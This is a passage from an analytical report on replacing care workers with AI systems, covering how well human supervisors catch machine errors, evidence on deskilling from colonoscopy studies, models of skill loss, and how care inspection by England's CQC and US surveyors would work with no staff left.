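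Pathologists resisted bad advice much better in a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). They diagnosed cases with and without an AI model, whose prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or about 2%. The trial defined harm as a pathologist adopting a wrong prediction, which happened in 12 observations, a tenth of the model's errors. These specialists made a diagnosis in every case, with the tissue images in front of them. A supervisor who only approves a machine's decisions has less reason to look closely, and may have only the machine's own record to check.

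*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, which found that people with AI support outperformed people alone in 85% of studies. On average, though, people and AI together did slightly worse than the better of the two alone. If the machine is already more accurate than the supervisor, a supervisor who overrides it may add errors as well as remove them.

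### How many errors get through

Suppose a care system makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets one in 500 wrong. That is two errors a day, or 730 a year. A supervisor who catches 80% of them misses about 146 a year, and one who catches 33% misses about 489.

A better system makes fewer errors, but the supervisor may also catch a smaller share of them. The table shows some combinations, including one in which the supervisor catches nothing.

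| System's error rate | Errors a year | Share caught | Errors missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 730 | 80% | 146 |
| 1 in 500 | 730 | 33% | 489 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 365 | 33% | 245 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 183 | 33% | 122 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 73 | 0% | 73 |

If the system's error rate halves but the supervisor's catch rate falls from 80% to 33%, missed errors rise from 146 to 245 a year. At that lower catch rate, the system would have to make about 70% fewer errors than it originally did to keep missed errors at 146. Once it errs less than once in 2,500 decisions, it makes fewer than 146 errors a year in total, so residents would suffer fewer uncorrected errors than before even if the supervisor caught none.

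The mammogram results suggest that when errors become rarer, a supervisor will usually miss fewer in total, despite catching a smaller share of them. At the rates Evans and colleagues measured, radiologists would miss 60 cancers in 1,000 mammograms if half showed cancer, and only three if 1% did. The game results show that detection can fall steeply enough to cancel out this gain. At the detection rates in the game, players would miss an item 80 times in 100,000 searches if it appeared in exactly 1% of them, and another item about 110 times if it appeared in 0.15%. These figures are only illustrative, because the real items covered a range of frequencies.

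The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. A software update might eliminate hundreds of late cups of tea but leave a handful of wrong insulin doses, so the number of errors would fall much more than the harm. Errors may also happen together. An update could give every resident the wrong dose on the same morning even if the yearly average is low, and a supervisor's inattention matters most in such cases.

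Catching 80% of such rare errors would be hard. A supervisor who reads 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift has about 29 seconds for each, with no breaks. If they wrongly queried just 1% of the correct decisions, they would raise about ten false alarms a day, compared with two real errors. After a few weeks, most people would start querying fewer decisions.

### Training and explanations

Skitka and colleagues tested several remedies on 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and the rest in pairs. Students told that they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong ones, and those told that they must check followed 3.31. Students who were warned about automation bias and told how to avoid it followed 2.59. Working in pairs made no difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction.

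None of these measures reduced omission errors. This is a serious limitation for care, where the most worrying cases are often those in which no alarm sounds and the supervisor has no instruction to question.

Long experience of the work offers more, but not complete, protection. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. The suggestions came from the researchers and were wrong far more often than a usable product's would be, so the drop may not be as large in hospitals. Still, the gap between the groups suggests that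 a service that replaces an experienced supervisor with a newcomer risks missing more errors, even before the experienced supervisor's own skills begin to fade.

Explaining an AI's reasoning does not reliably help supervisors catch its errors. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians, cited in *From model failure to system harm*, systematically biased AI advice cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and images explaining the AI's reasoning did not significantly reduce that loss. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check.

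Evidence that is quick to check may therefore help a supervisor more than an account of the software's reasoning, but it has to come from outside the system. In the case of the missed Parkinson's tablet, the machine's explanation of why it recorded the dose as dispensed could be accurate without revealing that the tablet was under the bed.

### Independent judgement and a lighter load

Another remedy is to make supervisors record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The evidence that changing the order helps is less clear. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first or second opinion. Doctors working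 with the AI did not necessarily do better than the AI alone.

Judging all 1,000 daily decisions independently would mean redoing the machine's work. A supervisor could judge a random 20 a day, but at one error in 500, that sample would include only about 15 errors a year. This might be enough to reveal a sharp rise in the error rate after a few months, but it would not protect the residents affected by the other 715 errors.

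Wolfe's group tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including slowing their responses and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was giving searchers short bursts in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right. These bursts also produced more false alarms. Planting known errors in a supervisor's ordinary work uses a similar idea.

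Giving each supervisor fewer systems to watch is a more direct approach, and the 1993 flight-simulator results support it, since people who had only the gauges to watch did well. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that evidence on time pressure is mixed. Extra time also helps little if people use it badly. In workshops that Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases and the kinds of answer the AI tended to grade badly, but doing so requires knowing the subject and the system's weaknesses.

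Supervisors of AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human input, have even more material to review. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly give permission stop paying attention to what they are approving. They recommend building deliberate pauses into the software, training people to recognise fatigue and rotating staff, but rotation is impossible in a service with only one remaining supervisor.

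### One person watching many machines

A remote supervisor divides their attention among many machines, often in different places. Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, in which a person takes over when a system fails or reaches its limits, from error detection, in which a person finds inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. A remote supervisor can be good at handover but poor at error detection, because the machine usually signals when a handover is needed.

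Driverless taxis are the best-known example. In November 2023 the American company Cruise, whose owner General Motors has since stopped funding the taxi service, said that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time and that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles. If one assistant covers 15 cars that each need help 2% of the time, an average of 0.3 cars need it at any moment. With 20 cars that each need help 4% of the time, the average is 0.8, so the assistant would be busy for most of the shift.

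Averages don't show how often calls coincide. If the cars needed help independently, two or more would need it at once about 4% of the time in the first case and 19% in the second. A team that shares calls can cope with this better than assistants who are each assigned their own cars. But a power cut or a blocked road can affect many cars together. In care, a heatwave or a stomach bug could set off alarms in dozens of homes in one night, and a lone remote supervisor would have to decide which homes to answer first.

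These ratios also leave out problems the car fails to recognise. In San Francisco in October 2023, a vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car's software misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. A remote assistant could hardly have stepped in during those few seconds.

A care provider that set its ratio by counting alarms would have the same gap. Suppose the 1,000 daily decisions come from ten homes, and the provider assigns ten more homes to the same supervisor. The supervisor would then have four errors a day to find and about 14 seconds for each decision, even with no time spent on alarms. If alarms already fill most of the shift, nobody is checking on the residents whose machines report no problem.

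## How skill fades and stops being passed on

Even a supervisor with plenty of time and only one system to watch has to know the work, and that knowledge may not last. Deskilling happens when people lose a skill because a machine now does the work that kept them in practice. Never-skilling happens when newcomers never learn the skill because a machine was already doing the work when they started. An occupation's knowledge disappears when nobody is left who can do the work, teach it or tell whether someone has learned it properly.

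These losses differ in how easily a care provider could reverse them. A carer who is out of practice can regain the skill by working with residents again, but a newcomer who never learned it also needs a teacher. If the occupation has disappeared, the provider has to bring in carers from elsewhere or work out good practice again by trial and error, and the mistakes would harm residents.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

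*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study. That study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more bowel cancer.

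*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The software, which marks possible growths on the screen, came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in about the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, while doctors were getting used to the software.

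All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience. Before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, when working without it, they found them in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms and for differences between doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89).

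The rate fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts, and only four doctors improved. There was no sign that the doctors had begun to miss the most dangerous growths, but they found too few of these for that to be very reassuring. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and the doctors found cancer in six examinations before and eight after.

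### Explanations other than lost skill

The centres became busier the same winter they introduced AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that doctors might have found fewer adenomas because they had less time or were more tired.

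The patients differed too. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which would tend to lower the detection rate, while the share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which would tend to raise it. The researchers could adjust for age and sex but not for unrecorded differences, and they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also points out that the study lacks withdrawal times, the time doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they drew the camera out. Doctors who hurried could have found fewer adenomas without any loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and add that they studied only one AI system.

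Lost skill alone may not explain another result in the paper. When the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier, although the difference could be due to chance. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that such software raises the rate by about eight percentage points. If only the doctors' unaided skill had declined, the software should have made up for more of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials overstated the benefit of AI, because the comparison groups in those trials may have included doctors whose unaided performance had already suffered from using it.

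Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two Israeli gastroenterologists, describe one such habit in a letter to the journal. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when they used AI, and infer that doctors wait for the software's marks when they should be searching systematically. A doctor who kept this habit when working without AI could miss an adenoma despite still knowing what one looks like.

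van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. The letter's example is a doctor who spends less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. In their view this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is absent or misleading.

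Whether a doctor has lost a skill or merely stopped using it makes little difference to a patient examined on a day without AI, but it matters a great deal to an employer, because a habit may be much quicker to correct than a lost skill. In reply to the letters, the researchers said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real.

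### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial has since tested whether any loss persists. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies done by 13 doctors in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across, a measure that needs no laboratory test but depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

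The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This is consistent with a modest lasting loss, but not with one as large as the Polish figure of 0.69, if the two measures are comparable.

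Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a difference in timing might reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so relying on AI may weaken unaided performance only while the reliance continues. The trial was limited because all the doctors went through the phases in the same order and some of the less experienced ones did few examinations in the last phase. The doctors also gained experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

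A three-year study at a hospital in Yokohama also found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 examinations, half in rooms with AI and half in rooms without. Doctors who already had high detection rates continued to improve in the rooms without AI, and those with low rates showed no significant change.

| Study | Doctors | Unaided examinations | When doctors worked without AI | Unaided detection |
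|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | 1,443 | On some days, while using AI on others | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | 2,120 | After the AI had gone | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced | 1,154 | After the AI had gone | 31.9% before, 36.3% after |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53 in total | 2,356 | In some rooms, while using AI in others | No decline over three years |

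The Japanese result weakens the timing explanation, because those doctors also used AI throughout. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the study reassuring, but noted that it covered a single centre and that the study team included developers of the AI system.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, found a more worrying pattern in the same data. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers when working without AI, compared with 16 in an equally large group of patients examined with AI. Henry and East suggested that the software might distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answered that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference in finding them. They thought it more likely that the two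 groups of patients differed in ways the study had not measured. Such differences could also have affected the detection rates behind the reassuring conclusion.

Together, these three studies suggest that doctors who keep doing the work are unlikely to lose their skill quickly and permanently. The doctors still guided the camera, inspected the bowel and removed growths themselves, while the software only highlighted parts of the image. A carer who moves to a remote desk stops washing, feeding and lifting people, so the colonoscopy results may understate how much skill that carer would lose.

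### Skills that people stop using

Research on trained skills that people no longer practise is closer to that situation. A 1998 meta-analysis of 189 results from 53 articles found that the average loss ranged from almost nothing immediately after training to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without use. If scores follow a normal distribution, a loss of 1.4 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the newly trained group to below about 92% of it.

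Skill faded less on physical tasks and those that depend on speed than on cognitive tasks and those that depend on accuracy. A former carer might therefore remember how to help someone out of a chair long after forgetting which symptoms need a doctor that night. This is a problem for a remote supervisor, who needs that judgement every day but can hardly use the physical skill.

Physical skills can fade too. In their reply to the letters about colonoscopy, Budzyń and two co-authors cite a 2016 paper by Haslbeck and Hoermann on aviation, where heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual flying skills. Those pilots could still practise in a cockpit, unlike a carer who no longer works at the bedside.

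Office workers can lose routine skills without leaving their occupation. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher in Helsinki, and his team. A group of accountants had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they no longer had the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Their job titles and years of service would not have revealed this in advance. A care provider that relies on a count of its experienced supervisors could likewise discover lost skills only when its machines fail.

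How quickly such skills fade is much less certain. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results from 35 manuscripts, found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations. The loss was minimal within a day and moderate to large over longer periods, but it did not grow steadily with time. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) assembled 1,344 results from 457 reports, partly because earlier reviews had relied on a modest number of studies, mostly covering short periods. Such short studies are a weak basis for predicting what a carer will remember ten years after leaving the job.

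### Learners who start with the machine

Future supervisors may never learn the skills they need to oversee AI. In a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work.

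The Next Web's *Never-skilling* reports that engineers with high scores asked the assistant conceptual questions or requested explanations along with the code, while those with low scores let it do the whole task or relied on it to find their mistakes. However, the engineers chose how to use it, so the high scorers may have been more curious or capable to begin with. The trial also tested learning from a single task, so some of the gap might close with months of practice.

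Medical educators have a similar concern. Natali (2025) calls it "upskilling inhibition" when AI keeps supplying answers and trainees miss the difficult cases they would have learned from. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, warns that trainees who learn anatomy and measurement only with AI may never be able to recognise its errors. The review acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers.

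Colonoscopy again provides evidence on the other side. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues compared three newly trained doctors who had learned with AI and three who had learned without it, using the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor performed without AI after training. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of examinations, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, a flatter kind of growth (12.5% against 7.1%), and spent about a minute longer on the inspection.

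Each group had only three doctors, so the more careful ones may have ended up in the AI group by chance. But the result is plausible, because the trainees could have learned to look thoroughly from the software's frequent alerts. Each trainee also had to complete at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. They did the whole procedure themselves, with an experienced doctor to correct them, and the AI flagged things they might have missed. The engineers with low scores, by contrast, had handed AI the task they were supposed to be learning.

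For care, this suggests that a trainee could safely learn beside a sensor that prompts a closer look at a resident, but would probably learn much less by only approving what the sensor reports. It is also unclear when to introduce AI in training. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues (2026) say in *Reply to Lei et al* that there is too little evidence to set the best time even for endoscopy, so their European guidance could only alert trainers to the risk of bias.

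Some skills may not be worth preserving. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says they no longer need to, because improved technology can deal with many of those complications. Mori and colleagues make a similar comparison with calculators, which save time but may weaken mental arithmetic. They would still protect skills that lives depend on, such as resuscitation.

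In Chehade's example, surgeons could see for themselves that the new methods worked. A care provider could let the skill of turning a resident by hand disappear if it had a reliable machine and a spare. Losing the ability to recognise that a resident is unwell would be much riskier, unless the provider had a way, independent of the machine, to find out when it had missed an illness.

### An occupation with no recruits

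A simple model shows how the loss of people and the loss of skill combine. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 experienced workers on the day that machines take over. Nobody new joins, 5% of those remaining leave each year, and nobody practises. Suppose also that unpractised skill halves every five years. After *t* years, the remaining skill, measured in current practitioners, is:

1,000 × 0.95^t × 0.5^(t/5)

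After ten years, 599 people remain, each with a quarter of their original skill. Their combined skill equals that of about 150 current practitioners. After 20 years, 358 people remain, with the combined skill of 22. These figures are illustrative, and no study has established that care skills halve every five years.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the position after ten years.

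| Assumption | People left | Skill each retains | Equivalent practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 599 | 25% | 150 |
| 2.5% leave each year | 776 | 25% | 194 |
| 10% leave each year | 349 | 25% | 87 |
| Skill halves every 10 years | 599 | 50% | 299 |
| Skill halves every 2.5 years | 599 | 6.25% | 37 |
| Half of each person's skill never fades | 599 | 62.5% | 374 |

The speed at which skill fades matters most. Doubling the rate at which people leave reduces the total from 150 to 87, but doubling the speed of fading reduces it to 37. The assumption about how skill fades also has the weakest evidence behind it. If half of each person's skill is permanent, the occupation still has the equivalent of 190 practitioners after 20 years, more than eight times as many as in the original model. The headcount doesn't reflect this difference, since 358 people remain in both cases.

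The model's assumption that 5% of workers leave every year is also too simple. At that rate, about 129 of the 1,000 would remain after 40 years, when even the youngest would be around retirement age. An ageing occupation would lose people faster over time. Care workers also change jobs far more often than the model assumes. If people left care for good at England's turnover rate of 23.6%, which includes moves between care employers, only 68 would remain after a decade, with the combined skill of 17 practitioners.

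Employers can sometimes rehire former staff. According to The Next Web, Ford has been rehiring engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong. This option disappears as former staff grow old or forget their skills, and an employer may not realise that it needs them until it is too late.

Adding up fractions of skill can also mislead, because four people who each remember a quarter of the job may be less useful than one person who knows all of it. If judging a missed tablet takes at least half of a carer's original skill, nobody in the original model can do it after five years, however many former carers are still available.

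A group may remember more than any of its members. If ten people each independently remembered a quarter of the facts, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them remembered any particular fact. Former colleagues probably forget many of the same things, especially rare emergencies that few of them ever saw, so the real figure would be lower. The group would also have to recognise which of its members was right.

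### What manuals and recordings preserve

A provider that expects to lose its last carers can write down much of what they know. A manual can record doses, hygiene rules, the order of steps in bathing someone and the signs that someone needs an ambulance. Video can show how to turn a person without hurting them, or what difficulty in swallowing looks like. This material would help a newcomer who had to start again.

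It is harder to write down how carers notice that something is wrong. A checklist like the one from Boockvar and colleagues' nursing home study is meant for people who already know what is normal for each resident. A manual cannot supply this knowledge in advance, because what is normal differs between residents and changes as they age.

Carers also learn which changes to ignore. A carer in a home with 40 residents sees dozens of small oddities in a shift and follows up only a few, partly because they remember how similar cases turned out. A manual that lists every possible warning sign gives a beginner far too many to follow up. Natali notes that tacit knowledge, rules of thumb and interpersonal skills are inherently hard to measure, so a provider can't easily check how much its manual has left out.

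Recordings would be more useful if they came with outcomes. A trainee could watch a resident at breakfast, judge whether they were becoming ill, and then find out what happened over the following week. This works well in radiology, where trainees can practise on old scans that look the same as they did to the original reader. But a carer also relies on touch, smell and conversation, which a camera captures poorly or not at all. A trainee watching a recording also could not test a judgement by interacting with the resident, for example by offering them a drink to see whether they would take it.

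The best time to make these recordings is while carers are still working and can explain what caught their attention. Written records are a poor substitute, because they often leave out what carers notice, and software trained only on them would have the same gaps.

Manuals also go out of date. A new drug may make an old instruction dangerous, or a new lifting device may require a different way of holding the resident. While people still do the work, they discover such problems and correct the instructions. After they withdraw, a manual could remain in use for years with an error that a working carer would have spotted in the first week.

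## How care inspection works and where its inspectors come from

An outside check on the service might still reveal a missed illness or an outdated instruction. An inspection regime is the set of rules, visits, evidence and penalties an outside body uses to make these checks. Inspectors do not work for the home, so they can keep inspecting it after its carers have gone. But they get much of their evidence from carers, and regulators try to recruit inspectors who have worked in care.

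### Registration and monitoring

A care provider in England must register with CQC before it can operate. According to *How we do our job*, CQC considers whether the applicant is suitable, whether there are enough staff with the right skills and experience, whether the premises and procedures are adequate, and how the provider plans to make decisions. A new service has no residents yet, so CQC judges it largely on plans and documents. Clyde & Co's *Rebuilding oversight* (2026) explains that incomplete applications were the main cause of delays, and that CQC changed the process in February 2026 to deal with them.

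CQC monitors the service between inspections. It collects complaints, reports from worried staff, comments from people who use the service, and local and national data. It has less data on social care than on hospitals, so it relies more on what people tell it. This information helps CQC decide when to visit, what to look at and whom to send.

### The visit

An inspection team for a hospital trust can have up to 50 members. For a care home, CQC often sends one inspector and an Expert by Experience, a person who has used care or looked after someone who has. In a full inspection, the inspector speaks to residents, visitors, staff, volunteers and visiting professionals, according to CQC's *How we inspect services*. The inspector also reads records and checks the building and equipment.

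When residents cannot describe their care, inspectors can use the Short Observational Framework for Inspection, which CQC developed with the University of Bradford. The inspector sits and watches, recording people's mood, how engaged they are and how well staff interact with them. CQC's *Short observational framework for inspection* explains that inspectors may use these observations in a judgement only if other evidence supports them, such as a care plan or what staff say when asked.

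The Care Home Environment's *CQC to use AI to help cut quality statements* reports that Chris Badger, CQC's chief inspector of adult social care, wants inspectors to spend 80% of their effort on observation and 20% on governance. This makes sense in a staffed home, where an inspector can learn more from an hour in the dining room than from a folder of policies. In a home without carers, the inspector could still see whether residents were clean, comfortable and occupied, but would have no staff to watch.

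### Ratings and penalties

CQC publishes a report after each inspection, usually with a rating. Newer reports also give a percentage score: 88% or more is outstanding, 63% to 87% is good, 39% to 62% requires improvement, and anything lower is inadequate. The provider must draw up an action plan for the problems CQC identifies.

If care falls below the legal standards, CQC can issue a notice with a deadline for improvement, restrict what the provider may do, or place it in special measures, which means close supervision. It can also issue cautions and fines, and prosecute when people are harmed or at risk of harm.

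Most of these powers depend on the provider being able to correct the fault. A manager can retrain a carer who lifts residents badly, but may be unable to change software that another company wrote. CQC could restrict or close the home, though residents in a remote area might then have nowhere to go.

### Nursing home surveys in the United States

In the United States, state agencies employ inspectors, called surveyors, to check about 15,000 nursing homes for the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). Federal law requires a standard survey of every home at least once every nine to fifteen months, according to KFF's *A Closer Look at Deficiencies in Nursing Homes*, whereas CQC sets its priorities mainly by risk. Complaints can also trigger a visit. State agencies must investigate the most serious ones on site within three business days, according to testimony on nursing home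 oversight (Bliss, 2023).

CMS also checks the surveyors. A federal team inspects some homes again within 60 days of the state's inspection and compares the results. These repeat visits can reveal problems the first team overlooked, although some differences will reflect changes in the home since then. CMS planned fewer of these checks for the 2026 fiscal year because of the 2025 government shutdown. A second team would be less help in an unstaffed home, where both teams would have to rely on the same machine-written records.

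### Evidence that disappears with the staff

CQC's *Evidence categories* divides the evidence for an assessment into six kinds. Withdrawal would affect each of them differently.

| Evidence | Typical sources now | With no care staff |
|---|---|---|
| People's experience | Residents, families, advocates | Remains, but many residents cannot describe their care |
| Staff and leaders | Interviews, surveys, whistleblowing | Only managers, engineers and remote staff are left |
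| Partners | Councils, other providers, professional bodies | Remains if outside professionals still visit |
| Observation | Staff practice, equipment, surroundings | Residents, machines and building only |
| Processes | Audits, incident reports, care records | Mostly written by the system under inspection |
| Outcomes | Deaths, emergency admissions, infections | Remains where hospitals or other outsiders record it |

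Interviews let an inspector test what carers know and compare their accounts with the records. For example, an inspector can ask a carer what she would do if a resident began to choke. If a chart shows that two people turned a resident every two hours all night, but the night carer says she was alone, the inspector has a discrepancy to investigate.

Carers' records also have faults, because people forget to make entries, fill them in at the end of a shift or invent them. Machine logs are usually more complete, and they cover the night, when a carer might write only that a resident slept well. An inspector could use them to find out how long each resident waited after pressing a call button, which few paper records would show.

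Inspection is difficult because one system both provides the care and records it. When the woman missed her Parkinson's tablet, the machine could not detect whether she had swallowed it, so it missed the error and recorded no problem. When several carers write the notes, they are less likely to all miss the same error, and the inspector can question them separately.

Records of hospital admissions and deaths are more independent, because people outside the home make them. Until recently, however, CQC made little use of outcomes. *Review into the operational effectiveness of the Care Quality Commission* (Dash, 2024) examined 980 assessments from the first eight months of CQC's current framework, across all the sectors it regulates. Three-quarters of them covered whether care was safe, but only 38% covered whether it was effective. About a third of that 38%, or roughly 13% of all assessments,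 considered how the provider monitored and improved outcomes. Of the assessments that covered safety, 98% considered staffing. CQC was therefore relying heavily on evidence that would disappear if human workers withdrew, while neglecting some evidence that would still be available.

A single home's outcomes are also hard to interpret. If ten residents die in a normal year, chance alone can easily move that number up or down by three, so an inspector might need several years of figures to be confident that a home had become more dangerous. Pooling results from many homes that use the same system would help, as long as their residents were similar enough to compare.

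### CQC's position on AI

CQC set out its expectations in May 2026 in *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, which states that AI can "enhance, but not replace human decision making". Providers must monitor and evaluate its output continuously, train the people who use it, and have clear ways of dealing with any harm it causes. CQC links these principles to regulations it already enforces, including those on safe care and good governance.

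CQC judges whether a service meets the required standards, whatever equipment it uses, and does not assess or approve particular technologies. Using AI neither guarantees nor rules out any rating. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, a separate body, regulates software that counts as a medical device. The risks CQC lists include mistakes discovered only after they have harmed someone, the deskilling of people who use AI, and uncertainty about who is liable.

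A care service with no human decision-maker would breach the first principle. It would also have trouble meeting the legal standards for staffing. According to CQC's guide for care workers, providers must have enough qualified, competent and experienced staff to meet the fundamental standards of care. A provider might argue that good machines reduce the number of staff it needs, but it would be hard to argue that it needs none. CQC would therefore probably refuse to register a care home that planned to open with no staff.

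A home is more likely to register with a full team and lose it gradually. The provider could keep one employee and describe that person as the decision-maker. CQC's statement does not define which decisions a human must make. A machine that releases a tablet at noon carries out a doctor's earlier decision, but a machine that works out whether to release a second tablet makes a new one. If a remote supervisor approves each such decision at a glance, the service arguably still satisfies the principle.

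An inspector could test the arrangement by asking how often the supervisor had overruled the system in the past month, and why in a few of those cases. A supervisor who had never overruled it might have an excellent system or might not be checking its decisions. To tell which, the inspector would need separate evidence of errors and enough knowledge of care to recognise that evidence.

CQC's policy of not approving technologies also becomes harder to maintain as a service becomes more automated. In a staffed home, carers can work around poor software, so an inspector can reasonably judge the care and leave the software to others. Where machines provide nearly all the care, an inspector can hardly judge the care without judging the machines. CQC is considering what providers' use of AI means for how it registers, assesses and rates services, and it may write guidance for particular sectors.

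### How many records an inspector has to check

An inspector can read only some of a home's records. Suppose 2% of care episodes (a wash, a meal or a dose of medicine, for example) are faulty, and the inspector picks 30 files at random, each describing one episode. The chance that at least one contains a fault is:

1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 45%

More often than not, the inspector would see nothing wrong. The inspector would need 149 files to have a 95% chance of including at least one fault.

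This assumes that the inspector recognises every fault. An inspector who recognises only half of them will find a fault in 1% of the files, so they have a 26% chance of finding at least one in 30 files and would need to check 299 for a 95% chance. The table extends the calculation to less competent inspectors.

| Share of faults recognised | Chance that 30 files reveal a fault | Files needed for 95% certainty |
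|---|---|---|
| All | 45% | 149 |
| Half | 26% | 299 |
| A quarter | 14% | 598 |
| A tenth | 6% | 1,497 |
| None | 0% | No number is enough |

An inspector who is half as likely to recognise a fault must read about twice as many records to have the same chance of finding one, which soon becomes impractical for a human. Software could search every record in the home, so it would not need to sample, but it could still fail to recognise faults. Reading the whole log is also no better than reading 30 entries if the log itself is wrong.

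Finding no faults in a sample of files is weaker evidence than it looks. If an inspector who recognises every fault finds none in 30 files, the true fault rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at the 95% confidence level. If the inspector recognises only half the faults, the rate could be as high as about 19%.

In practice, inspectors choose files based on what they already know, and good information makes them much more likely to find a fault than choosing at random would. If a carer's tip leads the inspector to a group of files in which 10% are faulty, a sample of 30 will include at least one faulty file 96% of the time. Families' complaints can provide similar leads. Without staff, the inspector therefore has fewer people to interview and a poorer idea of where to look.

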